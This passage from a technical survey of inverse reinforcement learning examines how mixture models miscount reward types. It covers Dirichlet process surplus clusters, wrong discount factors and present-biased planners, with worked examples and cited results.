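Zhu and colleagues proved a related result about differences in temperature, for models that force all rewards to the same size. Suppose a population has K reward functions and H temperatures, where H is at least two. A model with K × H reward types and one common temperature cannot reproduce the population's behaviour if the trajectories are long enough and every state can be reached from every other.

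Zhu and colleagues also simulated two reward functions and two temperatures on an 8 by 10 grid. Four reward types with a common temperature predicted new trajectories worse than the correct model by about 0.002 nats per action. This small difference adds up to about 650 nats over 300 trajectories of 1,000 steps. A gap that large would strongly favor extra clusters in a Dirichlet process mixture, which can add them. The comparison fixed the number of clusters, so it did not test this.

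A poor fit doesn't always raise the number of reward types. In the data on migrating storks, the best model with a common temperature had three reward types, and the best model overall had four reward types and three temperatures. The comparison used the Bayesian information criterion, a score that penalises extra parameters and is better when lower. The common-temperature model scored 179 points worse than the best model, so temperature clearly mattered. But a model with three reward types and three temperatures came within 2 points of the best, so support for the fourth type is weak. With or without that fourth type, assuming a common temperature did not inflate the number of reward types here.

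### Surplus clusters that have nothing to do with bias

An analyst who finds more types than expected can't assume that a behavioural bias is responsible, because Dirichlet process mixtures produce too many clusters even when the model of each cluster is correct. Miller and Harrison proved this for data from a single bell curve, using a model that assumed bell curves of exactly the right width. With α fixed at 1, the posterior probability of one cluster went to zero as the data grew, and they note that the proof extends to any other fixed α.

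The prior explains most of this. Any particular observation is unlikely to be set apart from the rest, but there are n ways to choose one, and at α = 1 these n groupings together have n/(n − 1) times the prior probability of the single cluster. Isolating an ordinary observation worsens the fit only a little, by an amount that does not grow with n, so the single cluster can never become certain. Groupings that set apart two observations, three observations and so on add further terms in proportion to 1/2, 1/3 and so on, and the sum of these terms grows without limit as n increases.

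These surplus clusters are small. Ascolani (2026), in *Posterior concentration and adaptation of the mixing measure in Dirichlet process mixtures*, studies data from K true components when the model has the right component shape. The number of clusters grows in proportion to log n, at least when α is large enough, but the share of observations outside the K main clusters shrinks almost as fast as 1/√n. The proof covers components that differ only in location, such as bell curves with different centres, and does not extend to policies. If policies behave similarly, a type with a large and stable share is unlikely to come from the prior alone. The false type in the fork example has such a share, since it keeps half the pool however many people join.

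Estimating α instead of fixing it can correct this kind of overcounting. In *Clustering consistency with Dirichlet process mixtures*, Ascolani, Lijoi and colleagues (2022) gave α its own prior and proved that the count then converges to the truth for components that have a bounded range and do not overlap. With any fixed α, the count does not converge to the truth in that setting. Estimating α works there because α shrinks towards zero as data accumulate. It won't remove a type caused by impatience, because the evidence for that type grows faster than the penalty. Reducing α from 1 to 0.01 adds 4.6 nats to the penalty on the second cluster at the fork, while one more choice from each person adds 7.8 nats in its favour.

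Merging extra clusters after fitting has the same limitation. Alamichel, Bystrova and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian mixture models (in)consistency for the number of clusters*, show that overcounting affects a broad family of priors beyond the Dirichlet process. They also extend a merging procedure by Guha and colleagues and prove that it recovers the true number of clusters when the component model is right. Two clusters of ten people with far-goal values of 0.76 and 2.00 are neither tiny nor close together, so such a procedure is unlikely to merge them.

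Software can add clusters too. Katupilla and Lakshminath spread their sampler over several processors, each of which adjusted the cluster rewards separately. Their program merged two clusters only if their rewards agreed to within a millionth, so small random differences caused it to count one cluster as several. With sixteen processors, it reported 16 to 18 clusters in a pool with two true types.

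### When the component model is wrong

Assuming the wrong shape for each cluster is a more serious cause of overcounting. In *Finite mixture models do not reliably learn the number of components*, Cai, Campbell and Broderick (2020) studied finite mixtures with a prior on the number of components, which find the true number when the assumed shapes are right. They proved that if no finite mixture of the assumed shapes matches the data's distribution exactly, but such mixtures can approximate it arbitrarily closely, the posterior probability of any fixed number of components goes to zero as the amount of data grows. This happens even when the assumed shapes are only slightly wrong.

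As data accumulate, the posterior approaches the true distribution. A mixture with any fixed number of wrongly shaped components still differs from that distribution, and enough data will reveal the difference, so the model keeps adding components. If the analyst limits the number of components, the posterior typically settles at the limit. Cai and colleagues conjecture that Dirichlet process mixtures behave the same way.

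Both results describe what happens with unlimited data. Chaumeny, van der Molen Moris and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian nonparametric mixture inconsistency for the number of components*, asked how much they matter at realistic sample sizes. They generated fifty datasets of 10,000 points from four bell-shaped clusters, one of them a slanted ellipse. Even when a Dirichlet process mixture assumed the right cluster shapes, its sampler tended to visit groupings with more than four clusters. But analysts usually report a single representative grouping, and a good method of choosing one gave exactly four clusters in all fifty datasets. The result depends heavily on the method, since another popular one produced 161 clusters in one example.

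They then fitted a model that allows only upright ellipses. The same good method now gave seven clusters in most datasets, because the model needed four upright ellipses to approximate the slanted one. Replacing the Dirichlet process with a prior on the number of components made no difference.

The pattern was similar in gene data from 3,005 mouse cells of seven known types. Models with flexible cluster shapes found 8 clusters under either prior, while those with upright shapes found 16 under one prior and 18 under the other. Here, assuming the wrong shape distorted the number of clusters far more than the choice of prior did.

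Chaumeny and colleagues are somewhat reassured that the extra clusters mostly subdivided the larger ones, which leaves the results reasonably easy to interpret. I don't expect this to carry over well to reward types.

When a mixture model splits one reward type in two, the resulting groups can rank the same two goals in opposite order, as in the fork example. A reader could not tell from the numbers 0.76 and 2.00 that the two groups belong together, whereas a biologist might recognise the two halves of a split cell type as related because their gene profiles are similar.

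### A few levels of patience, or a whole range

Some wrong decision models do not meet the conditions of Cai and colleagues' theorem. If each person has one of two discount factors and the reward is unrestricted, then by the rationalisation formula each group's behaviour exactly fits a member of the analyst's assumed family. The pool is therefore a mixture of two components of the assumed form, even though the assumed explanation of people's behaviour is wrong. The estimated number of types should settle at two as data accumulate, apart from the small surplus due to the prior. An analyst could easily mistake this stability for evidence that the types are real. More generally, a pool with J reward functions and L levels of patience can produce up to J × L stable types.

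If patience varies continuously, each person has a slightly different policy, and the number of types in the fitted model grows with the length of the records. A rough version of the earlier calculation gives the rate for a large pool spread evenly between the two extremes at the original fork, on a scale where equal steps are equally easy to detect. Dividing a group in half carries a penalty of about 0.69 nats per person. The gain from dividing it is proportional to the number of choices per person and to the square of the group's width, so narrower groups need much longer records before they split. On these assumptions, the number of types doubles each time the records quadruple in length, from two after about 6 choices per person to four after 24, eight after 95 and sixteen after 380.

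Adding more people without recording more choices from each can raise the number of types only up to a limit. If each person makes m choices at a single fork, people differ in the data only in how often they picked the far goal. A mixture of at most m/2 + 1 types can reproduce any distribution of those totals that a continuous spread of patience generates. With ten choices each, the mixture needs no more than six types, however large the pool, again leaving aside the prior's small surplus.

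An analyst can check whether the types are slices of a continuous range by refitting the model to shorter portions of each person's record. If the number of sizeable types keeps rising as the portions get longer, they probably are. People could vary continuously in patience, but continuous variation in how much they value the far goal would produce the same pattern.

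## A wrong discount factor

An analyst who assumes one discount factor for a whole pool of people will be wrong about most of them. Each of these errors distorts the person's inferred reward by an amount that can be calculated exactly.

Suppose a soft-optimal demonstrator has discount factor γ and the analyst assumes γ′. The analyst needs a reward r′ that gives the same action values when the future counts at γ′, so r′(s, a) + γ′ E[V(s′)] must equal r(s, a) + γ E[V(s′)], where E[V(s′)] is the expected continuation value. Subtracting gives the formula from the previous section:

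r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + (γ − γ′) E[V(s′)]

The model computes V from the action values alone, so equal action values give equal continuation values and the same choices. In one step of a proof, Yao and colleagues use a version of this reward that depends only on the state reached. The correction then depends only on that state too, so a state-based reward can compensate for the error just as easily. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the general form of this formula for tasks with a fixed last step.

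Now take two people who share the reward r but have factors γ₁ and γ₂, with continuation values V₁ and V₂. Their inferred rewards differ by

(γ₁ − γ′) E[V₁(s′)] − (γ₂ − γ′) E[V₂(s′)]

If the analyst assumes γ₁, the reward inferred for the first person is correct and the whole error is in the reward inferred for the second. If the analyst picks a value between the two factors, γ₁ is the larger factor, and the future value is positive, then the first correction is positive and the second is negative. No choice of γ′ makes the two inferred rewards equal, because two people with the same reward and the same assumed factor would have to behave alike, and these two behave differently.

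### When the gap is large

The correction matters only if it differs between the actions available in a state. Ignoring a term for randomness, continuation values can differ by at most the range of one-step rewards divided by 1 − γ, so the correction can favour one action over another by up to |γ − γ′|/(1 − γ) times that range. An error of 0.01 in the discount factor can shift the comparison by 2% of the range if the person's γ is 0.5, and by the entire range if it is 0.99. Small errors are therefore most dangerous with patient people and long tasks.

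A wrong discount factor does not affect the inferred reward if actions have no effect on what happens next, because only the immediate reward then influences the choice. It is also harmless if all outcomes arrive after the same delay. Suppose someone with γ = 0.7 chooses between two goals worth 1 and 2, both five steps away. An analyst who assumes 0.95 will shrink both values to about 22% of their true size, (0.7/0.95)⁵, but keep their ratio. The error then looks like a wrong temperature, which only rescales the reward, as *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also notes. The error causes more trouble when delays differ, because it shrinks distant outcomes more than near ones.

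### A chain of three cells

Three cells, A, B and C, lie in a row. In each cell, a demonstrator can stop, which gives a reward of 1 and ends the run, or continue. Continuing gives no reward in A or B, but in C it gives a reward of 2 and ends the run. All demonstrators have λ = 0.2 and the same reward function, and the analyst assumes γ′ = 0.95. The figures below are illustrative calculations.

| Cell | Goes on, γ = 0.95 | Goes on, γ = 0.7 | True reward for going on | Reward inferred for γ = 0.7 |
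|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 98% | 50% | 0 | −0.36 |
| B | 99% | 88% | 0 | −0.50 |
| C | 99% | 99% | 2 | 2 |

The analyst infers the patient group's reward correctly but wrongly concludes that the impatient group dislikes moving. The inferred dislike is a quarter of the continuation value, so it grows as the prize gets closer. A dislike that grows along the path might make an analyst suspicious, although tiredness would produce the same pattern.

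This reading assumes that the reward for stopping is 1 in every cell. Fixing a reward like this is a common way to choose among equivalent rewards, which *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) calls a normalisation. If we instead assume that moving between cells has a reward of 0, the same choices imply that stopping is worth 1 in A, 0.62 in B and 0.08 in C, and that the prize is worth 1.08. That version describes someone who cares less about anything further down the chain. Both versions fit the choices perfectly, but both are wrong because the person only minds the wait.

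### Why a small error carries no guarantee

Most analysts would accept a slightly wrong discount factor if it led to only a slightly wrong reward. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, provide a framework for determining when an inference is still reliable under a wrong assumption. They treat a behavioural model as a function that takes a reward and returns a policy. The demonstrator's policy is the result of applying one such function, g, to the true reward. The analyst assumes a different function, f, and infers a reward that f would map to the observed policy.

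In this framework, f is robust to g if every reward the analyst could infer is equivalent to the true one. Skalse and Abate consider two standards of equivalence. Under the weaker standard, the two rewards have the same optimal policies, and under the stricter one, they rank all policies in the same order. Robustness also requires that f can produce every policy g can, and that the analyst's inference would be sound if f were correct.

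The soft-optimal and Boltzmann-rational models pass even the strict test when only the temperature is wrong, but they fail the weaker test when the discount factor is wrong. The theorem covers any model whose policies stay the same under potential shaping at the model's own discount factor, in any environment where actions affect what happens next. That includes perfectly optimal behaviour, and Skalse and Abate expect it to include most natural models. They found the result surprising because the discount factor "is typically selected in a somewhat arbitrary way".

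The 2023 theorem requires an exact match, but doesn't show how much a mismatch matters. Skalse and Abate guessed at the time that nearly correct discount factors would lead to similar optimal policies. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), they measured errors with the distance described earlier, which runs from 0 (the same ranking of policies) to 1 (the opposite ranking). They proved that any error in the discount factor, however small, rules out a guaranteed bound below 0.5 on the distance between the inferred reward and the true one.

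A distance of 0.5 is very large. Two rewards this far apart have almost nothing to do with each other, and a constant reward is 0.5 from every reward that isn't equivalent to a constant. The distance also limits the worst-case loss of value from optimising one reward in place of the other.

The proof uses shaping, which their three-state example illustrates. An agent can go straight from a start state to an end state, or visit a middle state on the way. Suppose the direct route gives a reward of 1, and the detour gives 0 on its first leg and 2 on its second. An agent with γ = 0.94 values the detour at 0.94 × 2 = 1.88 and usually takes it. Adding 94 to the first leg's reward and subtracting 100 from the second's makes them 94 and −98. At γ = 0.94 the detour is still worth 94 − 0.94 × 98 = 1.88, so the agent behaves exactly as before. But at γ = 0.95 it is worth only 0.90, less than the direct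 route.

An analyst who assumes a discount factor of 0.95 sees the same behaviour in both cases and so must infer the same reward. But at 0.95, the better route under one true reward is the worse route under the other. If the added and subtracted amounts are chosen suitably, the distance between two such rewards can approach 1, so any single inferred reward must be about 0.5 or more from at least one of them. A smaller error in the discount factor leads to the same result with larger amounts. Judging the rewards at the demonstrator's own factor doesn't remove the problem, because some rewards that are interchangeable under the assumed model rank the routes in opposite orders under the true factor.

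### What drives the theorem

The theorem is a worst-case result about an unrestricted set of rewards, so a single bad pair is enough to break the guarantee. In the chain of cells, a small error in the discount factor produces only a small error in the inferred reward. With the reward after a run fixed at zero, the inferred reward is about 0.013 from the true one for people with γ = 0.94, compared with about 0.31 for the impatient group.

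Skalse and Abate acknowledge that restricting the rewards might restore the guarantee, provided the true reward stays in the restricted set. Their 2023 paper gives one case where this works, in which only a single transition is ever rewarded and the discount factor therefore doesn't affect which policies are optimal. This case is narrow and excludes the choice between a near goal and a far one.

The choice of distance also matters. In the 2024 paper, Skalse and Abate also prove that no continuous behavioural model is robust to small changes in the observed policy, even when the discount factor is right. A tiny reward and its negative produce almost the same near-random behaviour, so a slight change in the policy can reverse the inferred ranking. Every finite record gives a slightly inaccurate estimate of the policy, so by this standard ordinary sampling error is as damaging as a wrong γ.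 The theorem about wrong discount factors is therefore weak evidence, by itself, that using 0.95 in place of 0.94 will do harm in a given study.

It does rule out the general defence that the discount factor was "close enough", since that argument also needs a claim about the rewards. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) cites this line of work when arguing that analysts should also collect behaviour on tasks whose rewards they already know.

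### From one person's reward to a pool's clusters

Skalse and Abate compare an inferred reward with the true one, but clustering depends on how one demonstrator's behaviour compares with another's. If everyone in a pool behaves alike, the inferred reward can be far from the truth for all of them without creating extra types.

The three-state example separates the two questions. With the plain reward, where the detour gives rewards of 0 and then 2, people with γ = 0.94 and γ = 0.95 take it 98.8% and 98.9% of the time at λ = 0.2. By the same calculation as for the fork, a mixture would need about 50,000 choices from each person to split the pool. If the detour's rewards are 94 and then −98, the same two groups take it 99% and 38% of the time, and about three choices from each person would be enough.

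Payoffs of 94 and −98 resemble those of a loan, in which the borrower receives a large sum now and repays a slightly larger one later. The decision depends on a small difference between the two. Investments have the same structure with the signs reversed. In records of borrowing or saving near the break-even point, a difference of 0.01 in the discount factor could produce a spurious reward type, while the same difference would go unnoticed in records of people walking to a shop. The analyst therefore needs to consider the size of the delayed payoffs as well as the likely spread of discount factors.

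Skalse and Abate show in their longer article that even an analyst who assumes the right discount factor cannot guarantee that the inferred reward will predict behaviour at a different one. So an analyst who has found a genuine type among patient people can't safely use its reward to predict what impatient people with the same values would do.

### Several experts who share one reward

The false-reward formula lets any one person's choices fit any discount factor. Two people who must share a reward are harder to fit, because the correction that suits one usually doesn't suit the other. Yao and colleagues build on this in the closest published study to the problem of people with the same values and different patience. Their study, however, assumes that the values are shared and tries to recover the discount factors.

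They consider K experts with different, unknown factors. The environment is known, and so is the expert behind each demonstration. For any guess γ₁, …, γ_K at the factors, a shared reward has to satisfy one equation for each expert i, state s and action a:

E[r(s′)] + γᵢ E[Vᵢ(s′)] − Vᵢ(s) = λ log πᵢ(a | s)

For K experts and n states, the unknowns are the reward of each state and the continuation value of each state for each expert. Once the analyst has guessed the discount factors, the equations are linear in these unknowns. Let Φ be the matrix of coefficients and b the column of right-hand sides. If attaching b to Φ raises the rank, which is the number of independent columns, no shared reward fits the experts. If it doesn't, and the rank is (K + 1)n − 1, exactly one reward fits, up to an added constant.

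With K experts and k actions, there are K × n × k equations and (K + 1) × n unknowns. Each additional expert adds n × k equations but only n unknowns, so a wrong guess of the discount factor becomes harder to fit to the equations as experts are added. If a reward does fit under a wrong guess, it may not be the true one.

Yao and colleagues tried this on three small simulated problems. In the toy problem, an expert chooses once whether to go straight to a final state worth 10, with a 95% chance of success at each attempt, or to pass through one of two intermediate states first. The expert has a 90% chance of reaching the intermediate state worth 6 and a 60% chance of reaching the one worth 7. The second problem is a grid with a small reward in one corner and a large reward in another. In the third, the experts must decide how close to walk to a cliff on the way to a reward.

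Yao and colleagues searched all combinations of discount factors in steps of 0.01. With three experts, a shared reward existed only at the true factors, in all three problems. With two experts in the toy problem, every pair of different factors had exactly one reward that fit perfectly. When they changed the transition probabilities and the discount factor, about 40% of those rewards transferred badly, meaning that planning with them lost more than half of the value an expert could have obtained. They report the two-expert test only for the toy problem, so the 40% figure is weak evidence about other settings.

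The three-expert result is also less conclusive than it sounds, at least in the toy problem, where the true discount factors are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.95. If λ = 1 and the expert stays in the final state and keeps collecting its reward, factors of 0.31, 0.50 and about 0.928 also reproduce all three policies, with rewards of 7.74, 9.63 and 11.64 instead of 6, 7 and 10. Yao and colleagues do not report this solution, and a search in steps of 0.01 would miss it.

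Solutions like this exist because the toy problem has only one state where the choice matters, so most of its equations are redundant. The third expert adds two new conditions, but its own discount factor and continuation value can be set to satisfy them. The two grids have many more states where choices matter, so the true factors may well be the only exact solution there.

### Recovering the order of patience

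Exact policies are available only in simulation, and searching a fine grid is slow because even three experts require about a million combinations of discount factors. Yao and colleagues therefore developed two practical algorithms, one for flawless planners and one for soft-optimal planners. Both search over the discount factors and solve for a reward at each guess.

Neither algorithm recovered the discount factors accurately. In the toy problem, the soft-optimal version returned 0.53, 0.82 and 0.98 for true values of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.95. In the cliff problem, it returned 0, 0.31 and 0.55 for 0, 0.2 and 0.52. It never underestimated a factor in the three problems. But both algorithms ranked the experts correctly by patience every time.

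The rewards were often good despite the inaccurate discount factors. In new environments, the version for flawless planners lost at most 4% of the attainable value on average. The soft-optimal version did as well on the two grids but lost 21% in the toy problem, where it got the reward of the first state wrong.

A common maximum-likelihood objective discounts the log probability of later choices by γ. Yao and colleagues also prove that maximising it over the discount factors as well as the reward need not reproduce the experts' policies. Changing a discount factor changes how much each choice counts, so the objective can improve without the model describing any expert better. A likelihood that counts all choices equally, like the one in Choi and Kim's mixture, doesn't have this particular flaw.

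Yao and colleagues assume that they know which expert produced each demonstration and that all the experts share a reward. Neither can be taken for granted in a mixed pool. The shared reward matters more. A mixture over rewards removes that constraint by giving each cluster its own reward, so each cluster can again fit perfectly at the wrong discount factor. Yao and colleagues leave the case where rewards and horizons both vary to future work. They tested no human data, and their largest experiment had three experts.

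### Choosing a wrong factor on purpose

*On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu, 2025) argues that an analyst with little data may do better by deliberately choosing a wrong discount factor. Assuming a smaller factor than the true one shortens the horizon over which the model plans. This makes the model simpler and so less likely to fit chance patterns in a small dataset.

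They prove a bound on the value lost when someone plans with the learned reward and the shortened horizon together. If N is the number of observed choices, n the number of states and M the number of policies that could be optimal at the assumed factor γ′, then with probability at least 1 − p the loss is no more than

2R/(1 − γ′)² × √(log(nM/2p)/(2N)) + R/(1 − γ) − R/(1 − γ′)

where R is the largest possible reward and γ′ is below the true γ. The term with the square root is the error from estimating the reward. It grows with γ′, because a longer horizon allows more policies to be optimal, and shrinks as data accumulate. The remaining terms are the price of planning over too short a horizon, and they fall to zero as γ′ approaches γ. Somewhere in between there may be a best compromise.

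The bound explains the direction of the effect much better than its size. With γ = 0.99, the worst possible loss is 100R, and at γ′ = 0.9 the bound's term for the shorter horizon alone is already 90R. The argument also depends on restricting the rewards. If any reward is allowed, every policy can be optimal at every discount factor, so a shorter horizon does not reduce the number of policies that can be optimal. Xu and colleagues therefore consider only rewards with a unique best immediate action in each state. Their claim that just one policy remains at γ′ = 0 also requires that action to be the same under all the candidate rewards.

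The experiments are more persuasive. Xu and colleagues ran two standard algorithms on four kinds of grid task where the expert's discount factor was 0.99, and counted the states where the learned policy's action differed from the expert's. For both algorithms, a factor below 0.99 gave the fewest errors at every amount of data. As the data grew, the best factor first fell sharply and then gradually rose. Analysts can find a good factor without knowing the expert's. Xu and colleagues held back 20% of the expert's choices, tried twenty factors on the rest and kept the one that best predicted the held-back choices. This did almost as well as choosing the factor with full knowledge of the expert's policy.

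They measure success by agreement with the expert's actions. The learned reward is better in the sense that planning with it over the shortened horizon produces actions closer to the expert's, though it may still be further from what the expert values. This hardly matters when the goal is to have a robot copy a skilled driver, but it is a serious problem when the goal is to sort drivers by their values.

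Assuming a shorter horizon for everyone in a mixture doesn't remove a split caused by patience, but it changes how the split is described. If the analyst of the three-cell chain assumes a discount factor of 0.7 instead of 0.95, the impatient group gets the true reward and the patient group appears to enjoy moving, with a reward of 0.48 for going on from A and 0.50 from B. The pool still has two types, but the label "dislikes moving" has become "likes moving". An analyst who refits the pool at several plausible discount factors and sees the labels change this way has good reason to suspect that the types differ in patience.

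Tuning the factor separately for each cluster would be worse. Small clusters have less data, so cross-validation may give them a different factor from large ones, and the inferred reward depends on the factor. Suppose everyone in the chain has γ = 0.95, but cross-validation gives 0.9 for a large cluster and 0.7 for a small one. The inferred reward for going on from A will be about 0.10 in the large cluster and 0.48 in the small one, even though members of both have the same values and patience. Xu and colleagues studied one expert at a time, and how often this would happen in a real mixture is untested. Using a single factor for the whole pool avoids this problem but fits the small clusters less well.

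## Present bias and changing plans

The impatient people in the last section discounted at a constant rate, so they never abandoned their own plans. The smoker who resolved in the morning not to smoke but smoked in the evening does not fit constant-rate discounting at any γ.

Economists usually describe her with quasi-hyperbolic discounting, which gives a reward received now a weight of 1 and later rewards weights of βγ, βγ², βγ³ and so on. Laibson added the present-bias factor β in 1997 to the exponential model that Samuelson proposed in 1937 (Reddinger, 2025). Psychologists more often use hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward t steps away has a weight of 1/(1 + kt), and a larger k means steeper discounting. The table shows how much a reward counts relative to the same reward one step earlier.

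| Discounting | Now to step 1 | Step 1 to 2 | Step 2 to 3 | Step 9 to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, γ = 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Quasi-hyperbolic, β = 0.5, γ = 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Hyperbolic, k = 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.91 |

In the last two rows, waiting one more step substantially lowers a reward's value only when the earlier reward is close. People who discount this way plan to wait for the later reward, then abandon the plan when the earlier one is near.

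### How one person becomes two types

Suppose someone with β = 0.5 and γ = 1 can have a snack worth 1 at noon or a meal worth 1.5 at one o'clock, and each step is an hour. At noon the meal counts as only 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75, so they take the snack. If they have to order at eleven, the snack counts as 0.5 and the meal as 0.75, so they order the meal. (This example and the other calculations with β in this section are illustrative.)

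No fixed values for the two foods can explain both choices under exponential discounting. Let x be the value of the snack, y the value of the meal, and γ′ any discount factor the analyst assumes. Taking the snack at noon requires x > γ′y. Ordering the meal at eleven requires γ′x < γ′²y, which simplifies to x < γ′y.

If this person's choices are somewhat random, the analyst can still fit a reward to them, but needs a different one for each time of day. At λ = 0.2, the person takes the snack 78% of the time at noon and orders the meal 78% of the time at eleven. If the analyst assumes γ′ = 1 and fixes the snack's reward at 1, the noon choices imply that the meal is worth 0.75, and the eleven o'clock choices imply 1.25. The best single value is 1, which wrongly predicts an even split at both times.

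Choi and Kim's mixture assigns trajectories to clusters, so it can separate the two sets of choices. Suppose the record contains ten trajectories of noon choices and ten of advance orders, all from this person. By the calculation used earlier for the fork, one cluster and two are about equally probable with five choices per trajectory. With ten choices per trajectory, two clusters are more probable by about 16 nats. The analyst would report one type that prefers snacks and another that prefers proper meals. If the trajectories are labeled with names, the mistake is easy to spot, because the same person appears in both types and the clusters match when the choices were made.

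A more flexible reward removes the contradiction but is still wrong. If the reward can depend on the act of ordering, the analyst can reproduce all the choices exactly by valuing the meal at 0.75 and adding a bonus of 0.5 for ordering it ahead. The person now stays in one cluster, but the analyst wrongly concludes that they enjoy placing orders. The analyst would put a colleague with the same tastes but no present bias in a different cluster.

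### Naive and sophisticated planners

How someone plans depends on both β and how they expect to act later. Suppose the same person is walking to a café worth 1.5. One step before the café, the short road passes a donut shop where they could stop for a donut worth 1. A longer road avoids the shop but adds extra walking worth −0.2.

At the junction, all the rewards lie in the future, so the planner halves their value. The café is then worth 0.75 by the short road and 0.65 by the long one, and the donut is worth 0.5. A naive planner takes the short road, expecting to walk past the donut shop. At the shop door, the donut is worth 1 and the café is still worth 0.75, so the naive planner stops for the donut. A sophisticated planner foresees this at the junction, compares the donut by the short road (0.5) with the café by the long road (0.65), and takes the long road.

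An analyst who assumes that neither planner has a bias will infer that the naive planner prefers donuts. Someone with no bias who wanted the café would take the short road, so the analyst has to conclude that the sophisticated planner enjoys the longer walk or dislikes passing the shop. Anyone with the same values and no bias would walk straight to the café and form a third type. Letting β and γ vary between people would not be enough to merge the first two types, since both planners have β = 0.5 and γ = 1.

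Shah and colleagues use a grid to illustrate the two kinds of planner. The sophisticated planner's detour in this grid is also more dangerous, because the planner could slip onto a square with a negative reward. An analyst who missed the reason for the detour would underestimate how much the planner dislikes that square.

Most people are probably somewhere between fully naive and fully sophisticated. *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Hyperbolic Discounting* (2021) describes these cases with a perceived β, the β that people expect their later selves to have. It is 1 for a fully naive person and equals the true β for a fully sophisticated one. In the donut example, people foresee giving in if 1.5 times their perceived β is less than 1, which means a perceived β below two thirds. If choices are free of noise, someone with a perceived β of 0.65 takes the long road and someone with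 0.70 takes the short one. A small difference in self-knowledge can therefore produce a large difference in behaviour, which a mixture model will readily fit as separate types.

Someone who gives in at the shop and buys a donut may have planned all along to do so if they felt impatient, so giving in also does not prove that their plan was faulty. *Competitive Credit and Present Bias* (2026) models borrowers whose patience varies at random, and who make a plan for each level of patience and follow it. The fully naive present-biased borrower is a limiting case of this model.

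### Inferring the bias and the preferences together

In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016) inferred present bias along with preferences. Their simulated agents walk around a grid containing a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a donut shop. Each restaurant provides some utility on arrival and some one step later, so the model can represent food that is especially tempting at close range.

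The agents choose by a softmax rule like the soft-optimal one, but they discount hyperbolically. For an action a taken in state s after a delay of d steps, the value is

EU(s, a, d) = U(s, a)/(1 + kd) + expected EU(s′, a′, d + 1)

where U is the utility and the expectation covers the next state s′ and the next action a′. Every agent acts with d = 0. When a naive agent predicts a′, it assumes that its later self will choose with a delay of d + 1, and so will weigh things as it does now. A sophisticated agent predicts a′ with the delay set back to 0, which is how it will really choose.

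The analyst doesn't know the agent's utilities, its beliefs about which restaurants are open, its k, its level of noise, or whether it is naive, sophisticated or free of discounting. Evans and colleagues gave each unknown a uniform prior over a limited range. They then computed the posterior probability, given the agent's path, of every combination on a grid of values.

One path leads towards the café but turns off into the farther donut branch. If the agent had only wanted a donut, the nearer branch would have been quicker. When the agent knows the area and the two branches are identical, it must, under the model, be either very noisy or naive. If it is naive, it must value the café more than a donut, but not by much. For example, let k = 1 and let a donut be worth 1 on arrival. The nearer branch is two steps from the start, the farther one three and the café five. If the café is worth V,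 the agent sets out for it only if V/6 exceeds 1/3, so V must be more than 2. It stops for a donut at the farther branch only if V/3 is below 1, so V must be less than 3.

Another path takes the long way round to the café. A sophisticated agent would do this to avoid the donuts, but if the noodle shop is closed, the agent may instead have wanted noodles, not known that the shop was closed, and settled for the café. The model allows for both explanations. On a map with no detour, a sophisticated agent may go straight to the nearer donut branch, since it expects to give in anyway. The same agent can therefore appear to have opposite preferences on different maps.

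Evans and colleagues also gave the model three trips by one agent, which ate donuts twice and took the long way to the café once. The model assigned a probability of 0.59 to the agent preferring the café, even though the agent had chosen donuts more often. A model without time inconsistency infers a preference for donuts and must treat the café trip as noise. A mixture model without time inconsistency could instead assign the café trip to a separate reward type.

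### How people explain the same paths

Evans and colleagues had no true preferences to compare these inferences with, so they asked people to interpret the same paths. In the first experiment, they told 120 people that the agent knew the area and showed them two earlier trips that suggested it preferred the café. The participants then rated four possible explanations on a scale from 1 to 3. They rated giving in to temptation highest for the path that ended at the donut shop and avoiding temptation highest for the detour.

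In the second experiment, people had no information about the agent's knowledge or earlier trips and wrote their own explanations, 31 for the first path and 40 for the second. They mentioned false beliefs and ordinary preferences more often than temptation, and the model also scored those explanations higher. For each path, the three explanations the model scored highest were the same three that people found most plausible. Evans and colleagues attribute the model's low score for temptation to the narrow range of utilities that explanation requires.

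Observers in the two experiments interpreted nearly the same paths differently because they had different background information. In the first experiment, they already had reason to think that the agent preferred the café, and temptation was one of the available explanations. An analyst with a few anonymous trajectories is like the observers in the second experiment, and often can't tell present bias from ignorance or an unusual taste.

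In the third experiment, 50 people saw the three trips and judged which restaurant the agent preferred. The café got 54% of the answers, close to the model's 59%. Evans and colleagues report a 95% interval of plus or minus 7 points, which includes an even split. If each person gave a single answer, the interval should be about twice as wide. The result shows that many people don't simply equate what someone chooses most often with what they value most, but it is weak evidence that they reason as the model does. Evans and colleagues list finding a better standard than human judgement among their priorities for further work.

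### What the choices can reveal about the reward

Even an analyst who models the bias correctly will be left with some ambiguity about the reward. Skalse and Abate (2025) worked out how much in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*. They allow any weights on future rewards, provided every run ends within a fixed number of steps. Without that limit, the total value of a run could be infinite under hyperbolic discounting.

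They first had to decide what good planning means for someone whose preferences change. In their example, buying a gym membership costs 1, exercising costs 16, and the benefit of 30 comes one step after exercising. With weights of 1/(1 + t), the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 to someone still at home. At the gym, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1. Skalse and Abate define three kinds of policy:

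- A resolute policy follows the plan that looked best at the start, so it buys the membership and exercises.
- A naive policy makes a new plan at every step, so it buys the membership and then goes home.
- A sophisticated policy takes its later choices into account, so it does not buy the membership.

Under exponential discounting, the resolute, naive and sophisticated planners would all follow an ordinary optimal policy. An analyst who assumes exponential discounting would therefore look for three different rewards to explain their behavior. The resolute person would seem to value fitness, the naive one to want a membership for its own sake, and the sophisticated one to find exercise not worth the trouble.

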